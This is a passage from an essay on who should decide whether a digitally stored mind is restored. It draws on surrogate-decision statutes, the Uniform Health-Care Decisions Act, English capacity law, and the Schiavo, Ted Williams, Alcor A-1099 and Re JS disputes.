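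West Virginia lets the doctor or nurse practitioner pick whoever seems best qualified, even if that person ranks lower on the list. A friend who spoke to the patient every week could be chosen over a brother who hadn't called in years.

More states have legislated since. In December 2024, Medical Futility Blog (2024) listed only Massachusetts, Minnesota, Missouri and Rhode Island as lacking a default-surrogate law. Legislators in the first three introduced bills the next year, according to the blog's *Default Surrogates* (2025). In March 2026, Wisconsin passed a narrow law that lets relatives move an incapacitated patient from hospital to follow-up care without going to court, according to *Governor Evers Signs Next-of-Kin Legislation* (2026) from WHA, which represents the state's hospitals. A similar law for stored minds could let Ines's relatives move her file to a safer custodian but not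 restore her.

### The Uniform Act of 2023

The Uniform Law Commission, whose members are lawyers chosen by state governments, writes model laws for states to adopt. Its *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)* ranks default surrogates in this order:

1. an adult whom the patient has named as her decider, even if only in conversation
2. her spouse or domestic partner
3. her adult children and her parents
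4. a partner who has lived with her for at least a year
5. her adult siblings
6. her adult grandchildren and her grandparents
7. an adult who has routinely helped her make decisions during the past six months
8. an adult stepchild whom she helped to raise and still has a relationship with
9. an adult who has shown special care and concern for her and knows her values

A spouse loses second place if either partner has filed for divorce, the couple have agreed in writing to a legal separation, or the spouse abandoned the patient more than a year ago. The patient can also rule somebody out by saying so to anyone.

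Anyone who searches Ines's messages should therefore look for the people she did or didn't trust to decide for her, as well as her views on being restored. If she once wrote to her sister, "You'd know what to do with me better than any of them," the sister has an argument for being first in line to decide. If she told a friend that her husband must never make medical decisions for her, he is excluded, however close they were.

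Delaware was the first state to adopt the Act, and Utah was the second (Medical Futility Blog's *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, 2025). Utah's list took effect on 1 January 2026 (Utah Code's *Default surrogate*, 2025). Oklahoma had adopted the Act by May 2026, with the added restriction that nobody may withhold the food and liquids a patient needs to live unless her advance directive specifically calls for it (Medical Futility Blog's *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, 2026). That same year, Hawaii's legislature was considering a bill to replace the state's older version (Hawaii Senate's *Relating to Health Care*, 2026).

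The Act bars default surrogates from making some decisions. If state law requires a guardian to get a court's permission for something, such as sterilisation (the commission's example), a default surrogate can't do it at all. Restoring Ines and deleting her are at least as serious, and a legislature could reserve both decisions for a court in the same way.

### England and Wales

Ines's daughter would have less power in England. The University of Oxford's *Decision-making* explains that relatives there cannot consent to or refuse treatment for another adult unless they hold a legal power such as a lasting power of attorney. If no one holds such a power, the clinician in charge of the patient usually decides. Nottinghamshire Safeguarding Adults Board's *Next of Kin* warns that professionals sometimes misapply the Mental Capacity Act because they misunderstand the term "next of kin". A patient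 can name anyone as next of kin, but the title doesn't give that person power to consent for the patient.

The decision-maker consults relatives. Procedures Online's *What is best interests decision making?* lists them alongside carers, close friends and anyone the patient has named, without ranking them. Ines's husband, her daughter and an old colleague would each give evidence about her, and none would outrank the others. But this arrangement relies on a decision-maker with no stake in the answer, and a restoration technician paid by the custodian isn't in the same position as a hospital doctor.

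### Patient, remains, property or data

All these rules are for patients. If a court classified Ines's backup as something else, other people would decide, under other duties.

| Legal category | Who decides | In Ines's case | What guides the decision if she left no instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient, under the Uniform Act | A guardian or default surrogate | Her husband if he still counts as her spouse, otherwise her daughter and son | What she would have wanted, then her best interests |
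| Human remains, in England | The executor, then the nearest relative | Her executor if still alive, otherwise perhaps her husband | The decider's judgment, with some regard for her known wishes |
| Property | The executor, then the new owner | Whoever inherited it | The will, then the owner's preference |
| Data, under the digital-assets Act | The fiduciary in charge of her estate | Her executor or a replacement | The custodian's terms of service |

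Ines's husband remarried after her death ended their marriage. If the law now held that she had been a patient all along, it would be unclear whether that marriage had ended. The Uniform Act covers divorce and abandonment but not a spouse who remarries after the patient's death, since ordinary patients are still alive. A court could hold that he stopped being her husband when she died, or that he abandoned her by marrying someone else. Either way, authority would pass to her daughter and son, who rank equally and disagree.

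The Act applies to an "individual", which it defines as an adult or an emancipated minor, and to health care that affects the individual's physical or mental condition. Before the list could apply, a judge would have to accept that a file is an adult and that running it is health care. If the judge did, a court could also appoint a guardian, who would take priority over everyone on the list.

English law would probably treat a cryonically preserved body as remains. Mullock and Romanis (2023), in *Cryopreservation and current legal problems*, conclude that the person is legally dead because no currently known means can restore consciousness or breathing. The executor has the duty to dispose of the body. If there is no will, the duty passes to the spouse, then to children, parents, siblings and more distant relatives, and finally to the local authority. The dead person's instructions about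 their body carry some weight but are not legally binding.

When relatives disagree, the judge usually decides which of them has authority and leaves the choice to that person. Mullock and Romanis describe the 2016 case *Re JS*, in which a 14-year-old girl with terminal cancer wanted to be preserved and her estranged father at first objected. The judge gave her mother the sole right to decide what happened to the body.

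This right is hard to extend to restoration because it exists only to ensure that somebody disposes of the body. It also fits Ines worse than it fits a preserved brain, because she lived for two more years after her scan and her family then buried her body.

If the backup was Ines's property, it passed to someone under her will with her other belongings, perhaps without anyone noticing. An owner has no duty to ask what the thing he owns would want, and he might not be a relative. Mullock and Romanis argue that the skill a cryonics organisation puts into preserving a body could turn the body into property, which would leave its ownership unclear. A custodian could make a similar claim about a file that its technicians produced.

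The remaining route is the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a model law of 2015 that most American states have adopted. It governs how a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act for another, such as an executor, gets access to the electronic records of a person who has died or lost capacity. Any choice Ines made in the custodian's online settings would come first, then her will, and then the custodian's terms of service. If she made no choice there and her will didn't mention digital records, the terms of service would largely control what her executor could do.

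That Act covers the disclosure of records such as emails and photographs, and it has no rule about running a stored mind. It also forbids a fiduciary from using access to those records to impersonate the account holder. Whether restoring Ines would count as impersonation depends on whether the restored woman would be Ines.

Nobody wrote these laws for a stored mind, and her relatives will argue for whichever category puts them in charge. When she left no instructions, only the patient category requires the person deciding to work out what she would have wanted. Since her wishes matter whatever the backup is, a court that refused to call it a patient would still have good reason to give that person the duties of a health-care surrogate.

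### Why put relatives first?

The Uniform Law Commission bases its order partly on research showing that most Americans who appoint an agent pick a close relative, most often a spouse, then a child. At 58, Ines was happily married and might well have picked her husband, but that is weak evidence that she would pick him now that he has another wife. The people in the research were also choosing someone to make hospital decisions, when the surrogate would usually still be part of their lives. DeMartino and colleagues noted that even for hospital decisions, nobody knew whether the different state rankings matched what patients wanted.

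The law also presumes that relatives know the patient, but in the hospital studies they were often wrong even with recent memories. After thirty years, the family's memories of Ines have changed, and a stranger who read her twenty years of unaltered messages might know more about her view of death than her son does. Her daughter still knows things that nobody wrote down, such as that Ines joked about whatever frightened her. That is a good reason for a court to question the daughter carefully, but it can do so without giving her the decision.

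Relatives' affection may outlast their memories. Ines's daughter has missed her for thirty years and would keep asking the custodian awkward questions long after a paid official had closed the case. The husband may still be fond of Ines, but he now has another wife to consider. A great-grandchild who never met Ines may never have felt any affection for her, though the law would presume it.

Speed is the best reason for a fixed list in a hospital. A doctor who needs an urgent decision can phone the first person on the list, and under the Uniform Act that person's decision takes effect without a judge's approval. Ines's file can usually wait while a court hears evidence about who knew her best, so ranking people by kinship loses its main practical advantage unless the archive is failing.

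One alternative is to rank people by closeness, as West Virginia allows. The Uniform Law Commission considered giving doctors this discretion and rejected it. A surrogate is supposed to check the professionals, but a doctor who chooses the surrogate can pick someone who agrees with the doctor. Many doctors also don't know their patients well enough to judge who is close to them. Both objections would apply strongly to a custodian that picked Ines's surrogate, but less to a judge who has no stake in the result and has time to hear witnesses.

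Anyone Ines named should have the first claim to decide about restoration. If she named nobody, a court should appoint someone who knew her well in her last years and still cares what happens to her, and use kinship to break ties. This would cost more than following a fixed list, because lawyers can argue for much longer about who was close to her than about who was married to her. A fixed list would be cheaper and good enough for routine matters such as moving the file or renewing the storage contract.

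### Descendants, digital friends and copies

If nobody decides for a century, the people with the nearest claim to decide may be Ines's great-grandchildren. The Uniform Act's list of descendants ends at grandchildren, so a great-grandchild would have to qualify in the last class, by showing special care for her and knowing her values. A Missouri bill that Medical Futility Blog describes would have let the "next nearest relative" decide, however distant.

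The Uniform Act's approach is better here. A great-granddaughter who has paid the storage bills for twenty years and read the messages has a claim to speak for Ines. Her cousin, who learned of the backup last week, is just as closely related to Ines but has little claim. If Ines, her children and her grandchildren each had two children, she would have eight great-grandchildren, and a rule based on descent alone would give all eight equal authority.

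Some of Ines's friends may be digital too. Suppose her colleague Tomas had his brain scanned the same year Ines did, and his family restored him last spring. To him, their last lunch was months ago. He remembers her better than her daughter does, and he knows from experience what it is like to wake after thirty years. The Uniform Act would place him in the ninth class at best, and only if the law counted him as an adult. A state that treated emulations as property would exclude him, even though he is one of her best witnesses.

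Tomas also has weaknesses as a surrogate. If he loves his new life, he may assume that Ines would love hers, which is the same projection that misleads relatives. He may also run on the same custodian's hardware and be nervous about offending the custodian.

A copy of Ines that is already running would be a closer source. Suppose Ines's family restored one copy five years ago, and somebody now proposes to run a second from the same file. None of the lists includes the first copy, although she remembers everything in the file. If anyone recorded her views in the first weeks after she was restored, that record is probably the best available evidence of what the second copy would think.

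Her current opinion should be treated with more caution. She is now 63, has made new friends and may not want to share her daughter with a double, or she may be lonely and want the only person who would understand her. She should rank above the relatives because nobody else has been the woman in the file. But she would be deciding about another person's life, and should owe that person the same loyalty that any other surrogate would.

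### When there is nobody

Hospitals already treat patients who have no relatives or friends to speak for them. In the United States, a court can appoint a guardian, in many places a public guardian, who is a government official serving when nobody else can. A public guardian won't inherit from the patient and doesn't work for the hospital, but is a stranger and often responsible for many other people.

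Some states avoid going to court. Certain lists end with a hospital ethics committee, which advises on hard cases. In California nursing homes, the attending doctor can act after a review by a team from several professions, according to Adventist Bioethics' *Default surrogate consent statutes*. In Mississippi, the last resort is the owner, operator or an employee of the patient's care home, within limits, according to Ross's 2017 list of state laws. The Uniform Act disqualifies such people unless they are the patient's family or partner. A 2025 Minnesota bill would let organisations serve as health-care agents if they had staff available to decide for people who have no one else, according to a summary by track.mn (2025).

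English law separates speaking for a patient who lacks capacity from deciding for them. Under the Mental Capacity Act's part on *Persons who lack capacity*, a health service body that proposes serious treatment must first check whether there is anyone suitable to consult apart from paid carers. If there isn't, it must instruct an independent mental capacity advocate to represent the patient. The advocate finds out what she can about the patient's wishes and argues for them, but the clinician makes the decision. According to the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), treatment counts as serious if, for example, its benefits and burdens are finely balanced. In an emergency, doctors can go ahead without an advocate.

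The English model suits stored people well, and most of them will eventually need something like it, because a file can outlast the person's whole family. Restoration would nearly always count as serious, and the emergency exception would seldom apply. An advocate for Ines could spend months reading her messages, tracing her friends' children and preparing the best case for each answer. The professionals closest to a backup work for the custodian, so someone else would have to take the clinician's role. A court or a public panel could decide after hearing the advocate. If someone left a file and almost nothing else, the advocate would find little, and the decision would rest on the person's best interests.

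An AI system has never had a family, and none of these statutes covers AI systems. The closest match in the Uniform Act is again the ninth class, an adult who has shown special care for the individual and knows the individual's values. A devoted user might claim to fit that description, but she knows the system only from her own conversations, which may be a few among millions.

Another question is which standard the decider should use. The usual legal view, which the *Saikewicz* ruling did not follow, is that best interests is the only standard for a patient who has never had capacity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. But the entry adds that someone without capacity can still care about particular things, and that a surrogate who wants what is best for her has to take them seriously.

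If a retired AI system has a mind, it may belong with such patients, or it may have been able to understand and weigh the question of its own storage before shutdown, in which case its developer could have asked it. Either way, an advocate who didn't work for the developer could look for preferences that stayed the same across many conversations and different phrasings of the question. Another running instance of the same model could help, as the restored Ines could, though its agreement would add little if both instances would agree to almost anything.

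### When the authority ends

A default surrogate has power only while the patient lacks capacity. Under the Uniform Act, this power starts when a qualified professional or a court finds that she can't make a health-care decision, and it stops when someone finds that she can. It also stops if she objects to a professional's finding, unless a second assessment or a court confirms the finding. Similarly, the principles of England's Mental Capacity Act, as reproduced by LAG, require everyone to assume that a person has capacity until somebody establishes that she doesn't.

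Ines may be confused for her first hours or days. During that time, her daughter could reasonably decide who should be in the room and how much news to give Ines at once. Ines may be able to choose her visitors on the first morning but need another week before she can deal with a contract. Somebody independent of the daughter and the custodian should assess her, because either might find it convenient for her to stay confused longer.

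Once Ines can decide for herself, her daughter can't insist that she keep running, accept a job for her or agree to an edit that would make her happier. The daughter also shouldn't keep control of the original file, because she had authority over it only while nobody could ask Ines. Ines should decide whether to keep the file, add a directive to it or have the custodian erase it.

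## What happens when relatives disagree or stand to gain?

If Ines's husband no longer counts as her spouse, her daughter and son, who want opposite things, have equal authority. Families in hospitals reach the same deadlock, and the law has several ways to break it.

### Breaking a deadlock

Some laws settle disagreements between relatives by majority vote. Under the Uniform Act of 2023, if a patient's adult children disagree, the professional in charge follows the majority of those who have given a view. If they split evenly, the professional asks any who haven't given a view, and if that doesn't break the tie, the state's other laws on incapacitated patients apply. Ines has two children, so if they disagreed, the vote would be tied. A third child would break the tie, even if he had barely known her.

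Voting can be more accurate than relying on one relative. If three relatives each predict a person's choice correctly 68% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 76% of the time. But brothers and sisters tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote gives a selfish opinion the same weight as a considered one. If Ines's husband voted too, restoration would lose by two to one. He objects because he has remarried, and the son objects because he would lose money, so their agreement is poor evidence of what Ines would want.

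A law can also avoid the deadlock by giving one person priority. If the husband still counts as Ines's spouse, he can refuse on his own, and the daughter could overcome his refusal only if he stepped aside or she got a court order. This is quick, but the outcome depends on whom the law ranks first.

In mediation, a neutral person helps the family negotiate but cannot impose an answer. A mediator might discover that the son would accept restoration if he could keep his inheritance. But the relatives may end up bargaining over something that isn't theirs. If all three agreed to leave Ines in storage and share the money, their agreement would not be evidence of what she wanted.

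An ethics committee can help a family work out what they disagree about. For example, the son may accept that his mother wanted to return but think her new life would be miserable. But most committees only advise, so Ines's children could ignore the advice. The committee might also hear only one side of the family, as happened in Robert Wendland's case.

A court can bind the whole family, either by choosing which relative decides or by making the decision itself. In Ines's case, everybody knows what her daughter and son would each decide, so a judge who chose between them would in effect be deciding whether to restore her, without appearing to. It would be better for the judge to rule on Ines's wishes directly and give reasons.

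While relatives argue, whatever is already happening continues. In a hospital this is usually treatment, which helps those who want the patient kept alive, but Ines is in storage, so delay helps her son and husband. The son could get most of what he wants by prolonging the case until his sister dies, and a judge should set a timetable that prevents this.

### Four family disputes

Terri Schiavo left the least evidence of what she wanted. She was 26 when her heart stopped in February 1990, and she never regained consciousness. *The Terri Schiavo Timeline Project*, by University of Miami ethicists, calls the dispute between her husband and her parents the most important end-of-life case since Quinlan's and Cruzan's.

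A Florida court made Michael Schiavo the guardian of his wife, Terri, and her parents, Robert and Mary Schindler, did not object. In 1992, malpractice claims against her doctors produced about $300,000 for him and about $750,000 for a fund to pay for her care, according to the University of Miami. Michael and the Schindlers fell out in February 1993. He claimed that they had demanded a share of the money. That July, the Schindlers tried unsuccessfully to have him removed as guardian.

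In 1998 Michael Schiavo asked a court to let him stop his wife Terri's tube feeding. Her parents, the Schindlers, said that she would want to stay alive. Richard Pearse, a lawyer the court appointed to investigate, reported that she had no chance of improvement but that the prospect of inheriting might be influencing her husband. In February 2000 Judge George Greer ruled that she would have chosen to stop the feeding.

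Altenbernd (2001), in *Guardianship of Schiavo*, upheld the ruling for a unanimous appeal court. Terri had made only a few spoken remarks about dying, but he held that these and the other evidence about her could meet the clear and convincing standard. He noted that both sides stood to gain financially. If she died while still married, her husband would inherit the fund, but if he divorced her first, it would presumably go to her parents. Each side suspected the other of being after the money, but the court found no evidence that either was.

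The dispute continued after Greer's ruling. Terri Schiavo's carers removed her feeding tube in April 2001, but two days later another judge ordered it back while the courts considered the Schindlers' claim that Michael had lied about her wishes. Mediation failed in 2002. Within a week of a second removal in October 2003, Florida's legislature passed a law that let the governor order the feeding resumed. Wolfson (2005), whom a judge appointed under that law to report on the case, listed a state law, a federal law, a governor and a President among the interventions. Schiavo died in March 2005, five years after Greer's first ruling.

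Ted Williams, the baseball player, left two documents that contradicted each other. He asked in his 1996 will to be cremated and have his ashes scattered off the Florida coast. When he died in July 2002, aged 83, his son John Henry had his body moved to Alcor. John Henry and his sister Claudia then produced a note dated November 2000, in which they and their father agreed to be preserved so that they could be together in the future, "even if it is only a chance". Their half-sister, Bobby-Jo Ferrell, wanted Williams cremated.

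ESPN reported that the family's lawyer said John Henry had written the note in a hospital room four days before Williams received a pacemaker. The note was on stained scrap paper that had spent a long time in the boot of John Henry's car. CBS News' *Ted Williams Judge Told To Butt Out* describes the evidence that persuaded Williams's executor. A handwriting expert matched the signature to one on a hospital form, and Claudia swore that her father had understood what he was signing. The executor then withdrew a request for guidance from a judge.

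Ferrell dropped her challenge that December, when a judge agreed to immediately divide a $645,000 family trust equally among the three children. The trust would otherwise have paid them nothing for ten years, according to CBS News' *Daughter Says 'Splinter' Can Be Frozen*. UPI (2002) reported that Ferrell had proposed this deal herself. That does not prove she only wanted money, because she had already spent $87,000 on a fight that would have cost $250,000, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Williams’ daughter gives up*. The Sun Journal reported that prosecutors later looked into a complaint about the note and said its authenticity was a matter for the probate court. By then Ferrell had settled, so no court ruled on what Williams wanted.

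The man Alcor calls patient A-1099 had been much more careful. He joined in 1985, signed a contract and donation papers, and put his arrangements into every version of his will. His daughters and other relatives signed promises not to interfere. But when he died in Florida in October 2004, his daughters had his body embalmed and booked a cremation for the next day. They said he had changed his mind in hospital.

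*The Cryopreservation of Patient A-1099* gives Alcor's side of a dispute with a man's daughters over his body. Jones, who wrote it, worked at Alcor and testified at the hearing. Florida law required two witnesses to show that the man had revoked his donation, at least one of them from outside the family. The witnesses were the younger daughter and a doctor who was in a relationship with the elder daughter. The judge rejected the younger daughter's statement because she stood to gain, since the man's trust would give money to his heirs if nobody preserved him. That left too few witnesses. Alcor also had a cheque for the next year's dues, dated three days after he had supposedly changed his mind. The judge provisionally let Alcor take the body, on condition that it post a bond in case the daughters won on appeal. Alcor had waited 23 days for the body, which should have started cooling within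 minutes.

JS, the 14-year-old in the English case, was the only one of the four who could tell the judge what she wanted. Her mother supported her wish to be preserved. Her father, whom she had not seen since 2008, at first opposed the plan, partly because he feared having to pay for it. He also worried that if she woke in 200 years, she might find no relatives, remember little and be in a desperate situation. He later said he respected her decision, then set four conditions, including that he could see her body after her death, which she did not want.

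Jackson (2016), in *Re JS (Disposal of Body)*, did not order anyone to preserve her and did not decide whether cryonics works or whether her wish was sensible. He described his task as "selecting the person best placed to make those decisions". An adult could have named her mother as executor in a will, but a child cannot make one, and without one the parents would have shared control of the body. Jackson made these orders:

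- The mother could make arrangements for preservation while JS was alive.
- The mother alone would administer JS's estate after her death, with the right to arrange what happened to the body and decide who saw it.
- The father could not apply to administer the estate, make his own arrangements for the body or interfere with the mother's.
- The Human Tissue Authority, the regulator, would receive the court papers.

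JS died eleven days after the ruling, and volunteers prepared her body for preservation. The hospital complained that the volunteers were badly equipped and disorganised, and that JS's mother had spent her daughter's last day preoccupied with the arrangements. Jackson made no findings about these complaints because he had heard only the hospital's account.

| Person | Evidence of the person's wishes | Outcome |
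| --- | --- | --- |
| Terri Schiavo | A few spoken remarks | A judge decided what she would have chosen |
| Ted Williams | A will asking for cremation and a later, disputed note agreeing to preservation | His children settled, and his body stayed at Alcor |
| Patient A-1099 | Signed papers over nearly twenty years, and a disputed revocation | A judge provisionally enforced the papers |
| JS | Her own statement, made with capacity | A judge gave her mother control |

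Only Schiavo resembles Ines in having left so little guidance. The other three had said something about preservation, so their families argued about whether to follow the instructions, which instructions came last, or who would carry them out. Families sometimes override even clear instructions. Istvan's *We need better laws to protect the rights of future frozen cryonicists* describes Danielle Baker, a 31-year-old American whose family had her cremated even though she had signed papers to have her brain preserved.

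The preservation disputes were also more urgent than Ines's, because cremation would have ended any chance of revival. They were about whether to store someone, while hers is about whether to wake her. Hoppe (2016) observes in *Justice Cryogenically Delayed is Justice Denied?* that if revival became possible, the companies would suddenly be looking after comatose patients, with all the duties that involves. Jackson could leave the decision to JS's mother because he was applying the law on dead bodies. If Ines is a patient, an English judge would have to decide what is in her best interests.

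### What relatives stand to gain or lose

The son's inheritance is the clearest financial stake in Ines's family. Under England's Presumption of Death Act 2013, if a missing person who was declared dead turns out to be alive, a court can make orders about property that others received because of the declaration. After five years, it can do so only in exceptional circumstances. A similar rule for restored people would probably protect the son, who inherited thirty years ago. But Ines really was dead by the standards of the time, and until a legislature decides what her heirs would owe her, he has a reason to keep her in storage.

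The same uncertainty could lead another relative to want Ines restored. If she had left most of her estate to her son and recovered it after being restored, she could write a new will favouring her daughter. A grandchild with debts might want her restored because she was generous.

Life insurance can also give people a financial reason to oppose or favor restoration. If an insurer could reclaim what it paid on Ines's death, whoever received the money would want her to stay dead. If a policy paid for her restoration instead, a relative who managed that fund for a fee would want her awake. After the A-1099 dispute, Jones advised members to fund their preservation through a separate policy that pays nothing to heirs if preservation fails. Mohammed (2024) reports in *Rest in Freeze* that about 90% of Alcor's members have a separate policy naming Alcor as the beneficiary. Such a policy removes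 an heir's reason to interfere, but it gives the custodian a financial stake of its own.

Someone who pays storage fees can save money by having Ines restored or by having her deleted. Paying may also give them a power over the decision that no law was meant to give. In 2003 a former Alcor employee alleged that John Henry Williams still owed $111,000 of a $136,000 fee, and that a director had suggested returning Ted Williams's body to him in a cardboard box if he didn't pay (*Ted Williams Tale Gets Stranger by the Day*). If Ines's son pays for her storage, he could force a decision before his sister is ready by threatening to stop. The other relatives should have a right to take over the payments.

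Restoration brings costs too. JS's father was ill and living on benefits, and he kept asking for a promise that nobody would charge him for her preservation. Jackson said the father could not be liable, but the fear still affected his position. Ines's daughter might worry about supporting a mother who needs hardware and electricity for decades. Or she might hope that a healthy mother with a job would support her at 85.

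A judge cannot tell which way a relative is biased just by knowing that money is involved. The judge has to ask how much each person would gain or lose under each possible decision, including keeping the mind in storage for another ten years.

### Grief, guilt and a second marriage

Emotional stakes are harder to measure and probably matter more in most families. Ines's daughter wants her mother back, while Ines's son may dread losing her again if the restoration fails. If he stayed away during her last illness, he might want to apologise to her or fear what she would say. There is nothing shameful in these feelings, but they aren't about what Ines would choose.

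*The Guardian*, a Washington Examiner article critical of Michael Schiavo, reports that he told the court he would probably want to remarry. Ines's husband has already remarried. He may be refusing to have her restored to protect his second wife from an impossible situation. He may also remember that Ines was jealous and be right that the news would devastate her. His marriage gives others a reason to check what he says, but he could still be telling the truth.

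Old quarrels can also dominate the discussion. JS's father asked that her mother make no financial claims on him and that her mother's family stay away from his. Jackson gave these conditions no real weight and said some had nothing to do with JS. Ines's children could similarly use the decision to continue an argument about which of them she preferred.

Deciding for someone else can be painful even in a united family. *The Effect on Surrogates of Making Treatment Decisions for Others* (Wendler and Rid, 2011) reviewed 40 studies covering 2,854 surrogates, more than half of them relatives of the patient. Most of the decisions were about the end of life. In the quantitative studies, at least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally from having to decide. They most often described stress, guilt and doubt about their choice, and the effects typically lasted for months and sometimes years. Nine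 studies also found benefits for a few surrogates, such as satisfaction at having supported the patient. Surrogates often said that knowing what the patient wanted eased the burden.

The review cannot show how much of the distress came from deciding, because most of the surrogates were also watching someone they loved become very ill or die. Ines's family had finished most of their grieving long before anyone asked them to decide. But they have very little evidence of what she wanted, and knowing what the patient wanted was what helped surrogates most. If they restored her, they might also hear every day what she thought of their decision.

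This burden can influence the answer. Leaving Ines in storage is the easiest choice to live with, because the family can tell themselves they will decide later. A surrogate who feels tempted to leave her there for that reason should be able to hand the decision to a court without anyone treating it as a betrayal.

One could conclude from this that people who loved Ines should not decide for her, because they mistake their own wishes for hers and cannot weigh evidence calmly when one answer would bring their mother back. The usual reply is that love is also why they know her and take trouble over her. Altenbernd noted that many patients in Terri Schiavo's condition lose their friends and family within a year. But Schiavo's husband became a respiratory therapist and was willing to annoy the nurses if he thought her care was poor, and her parents kept visiting for a decade.

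The reply is a good reason to keep relatives involved, but it does not help when they disagree. By Altenbernd's account, Terri's husband and parents were all devoted to her, but they drew opposite conclusions about what she wanted. Their devotion made them reliable guardians of her care, but it did not ensure that they judged her wishes correctly. Ines's relatives should therefore give evidence and watch over how the custodian treats her. If they disagree about restoring her, the final decision should go to someone with no stake in the outcome.

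### What to do about a stake

The mildest remedy is to have each relative disclose to the court what they would gain or lose, including personal stakes such as a second marriage. Michael Schiavo's disclosure did lead the court to appoint Pearse. But a judge who learns that the son has 400,000 dollars at stake still doesn't know whether he is lying about what his mother told him. Disclosure is worth requiring from everyone because it takes little effort and helps the judge decide which claims to check.

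A much stricter approach is to disqualify anyone with a conflict of interest. Under Florida Statutes' *Conflicts of interest; prohibited activities; court approval; breach of fiduciary duty*, a guardian must be independent and impartial and may not use the role for private gain. According to the legal blog Probate Stars, one Florida appeal ruling forbids courts to appoint any guardian with a conflict of interest. In that case, a man objected to his daughter as guardian because of a restraining order and because she was suing him and others to foreclose on a mortgage.

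If courts applied a rule this strict to Ines, almost nobody would be left to decide for her. Her son would lose money if she returned, and her husband's marriage would be in trouble. Her daughter longs to see her and might gain a new inheritance. Her friend Tomas, the custodian and any copy of Ines already running have stakes of their own. Most people with no stake would be strangers who know nothing about her. Altenbernd gave the same reason for refusing to treat every likely heir as suspect. When a patient has left no directive, the person close enough to decide usually also stands to inherit.

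A narrower rule would disqualify only people with a stake beyond ordinary family ties, such as a lawsuit against Ines or a contract to sell her work, and relatives who would gain a great deal from one answer when nobody can check the evidence for it. It might disqualify the son if the only evidence against restoration were a conversation that he alone remembered.

Disqualifying a relative from deciding is different from refusing to hear her. The judge in the A-1099 case applied a rule, then in force in Florida, that barred people with a financial interest from testifying about what a dead person had told them. The rule did little harm there because the man had left two decades of paperwork. In Ines's case, it could exclude nearly all the unwritten evidence. A judge should hear her relatives, then look for support for what they say in her messages or from witnesses who have nothing to gain.

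An independent advocate could do some of that checking. The Schindlers argued in 2001 that the trial court should have appointed a guardian ad litem, a person who represents the patient's interests in one case. Altenbernd thought this would mostly duplicate the judge's work and might let in unreliable evidence. The Schindlers replied in a later filing, *Petitioners’ Response to Court’s Request Regarding Guardian Ad Litem*, that nobody can be "both a neutral arbiter and a zealous advocate". The Florida Governor's Office (2003) reported that Wolfson also saw a continuing need for an independent guardian, though the governor sided with the Schindlers and had reason to welcome that finding.

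In Ines's case, the Schindlers have the better argument. A judge can weigh only what somebody brings to court, and her relatives may all leave out the same option. Her daughter wants her restored now, while her son and husband don't want her restored at all. Nobody in the family has a reason to propose restoring her in five years, after the law improves, though that may be what she would have wanted. An advocate could propose it and find the evidence for it.

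Courts can also reduce a relative's financial stake in the decision by settling the money first. Suppose the son inherited 400,000 dollars and a judge decides that Ines should have 100,000 of it to live on. If he pays only when she wakes, her restoration costs him 100,000 dollars. If he pays now into a fund, which supports her if she wakes and goes to charity if a court finally refuses restoration, he loses the same amount either way. This is hard on him if she never wakes. The judge could instead let him keep everything, which would also remove his financial stake but could leave Ines dependent on her daughter or the state.

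The Schiavo family discussed giving Terri's remaining money to charity, which might have calmed their suspicions if they had made it binding at the start. The Williams children instead settled the disputes over the money and the body together, so nobody can tell how much of Ferrell's objection was about the trust. If Ines's son still objects after a judge has fixed his share, his objection deserves more weight. A court can't remove the influence of the husband's marriage or the daughter's grief in the same way.

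Finally, a court can replace a surrogate who has already taken charge. The Schindlers asked for this in 1993, 2001 and 2002, without success. Relatives can use such requests to continue an argument they have lost, so a judge should look for misconduct, such as hiding evidence, refusing to consult people who knew Ines, or taking money from the custodian. If the daughter deleted a message in which her mother said one life was enough, the court should remove her, even if the rest of the evidence favoured restoration.

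## Could the organisation that stores the mind decide?

Letting the company that stores Ines's file decide whether to wake her has some appeal. Everyone in her family has a stake in the decision, and in fifty years they may all be dead, while the company may still be in business. Whoever decides will also need the company's help.

There is a reasonable case for letting the custodian decide. Its engineers know whether the file has errors, how restoration went for other people scanned on the same machine, and what it would cost. The company's duties don't lapse when a daughter dies or a nephew loses interest. The company might also protect Ines from her relatives, as Alcor did when it went to court to enforce patient A-1099's papers against his daughters' wishes.

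The engineers' knowledge of the file is a better reason to call them as witnesses than to let them decide. A surgeon knows the odds of an operation better than anyone in the patient's family, but still needs someone else's consent. The engineers might be able to tell a court that 4% of Ines's file is unreadable, but they never met her and don't know whether she wanted to come back.

The custodian may also benefit from a particular answer. If Ines's skills are valuable, it could restore her, charge for her work and then run more copies of her. If nobody will pay for her hardware, leaving her stored is cheaper than restoring her, and deleting her is cheaper still. Some custodians exist to restore people, and their staff may want to wake her even at a loss.

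Even a custodian that tries to weigh Ines's wishes honestly will reach a different threshold if it counts its own gain. In the earlier formula, with R = 3 for an unwanted restoration and N = 1 for a wrongful refusal, the threshold was 75%. If the custodian gains G from restoring her, measured in the same units, it will restore her when

(1 − p) × R − G < p × N

which gives

p > (R − G) / (R + N).

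If the custodian gains 1 from restoration (G = 1), the threshold falls to 50%. If it loses 0.5, the threshold rises to 87.5%. At a probability of 70%, the custodian that gains would wake her, but an impartial surrogate would not. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because the custodian could hide the influence of its gain by giving a lower estimate of R.

### How the law treats hospitals and care homes

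American legislatures have dealt with a similar conflict in medicine. The New York State Senate's *Health care decisions for adult patients by surrogates* bars a hospital's operators, administrators and employees, and doctors with privileges there, from being surrogates for its patients. It exempts the patient's relatives and close friends whose friendship began before the patient was admitted. A doctor who becomes a surrogate under one of these exceptions must stop being the patient's attending doctor.

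Delaware's rule covers fewer places. Delaware Code's *Disqualification to act as default surrogate* (2025) bars the owners, operators, employees and contractors of a nursing home or long-term care facility from acting as default surrogate for a patient who lives or receives care there. It exempts the patient's family, the person she lives with and that person's descendants, but not her friends. Utah has a similar bar for nursing homes and assisted living, according to Justia. Tennessee also bars the provider treating the patient and that provider's employees, with some exceptions (FindLaw).

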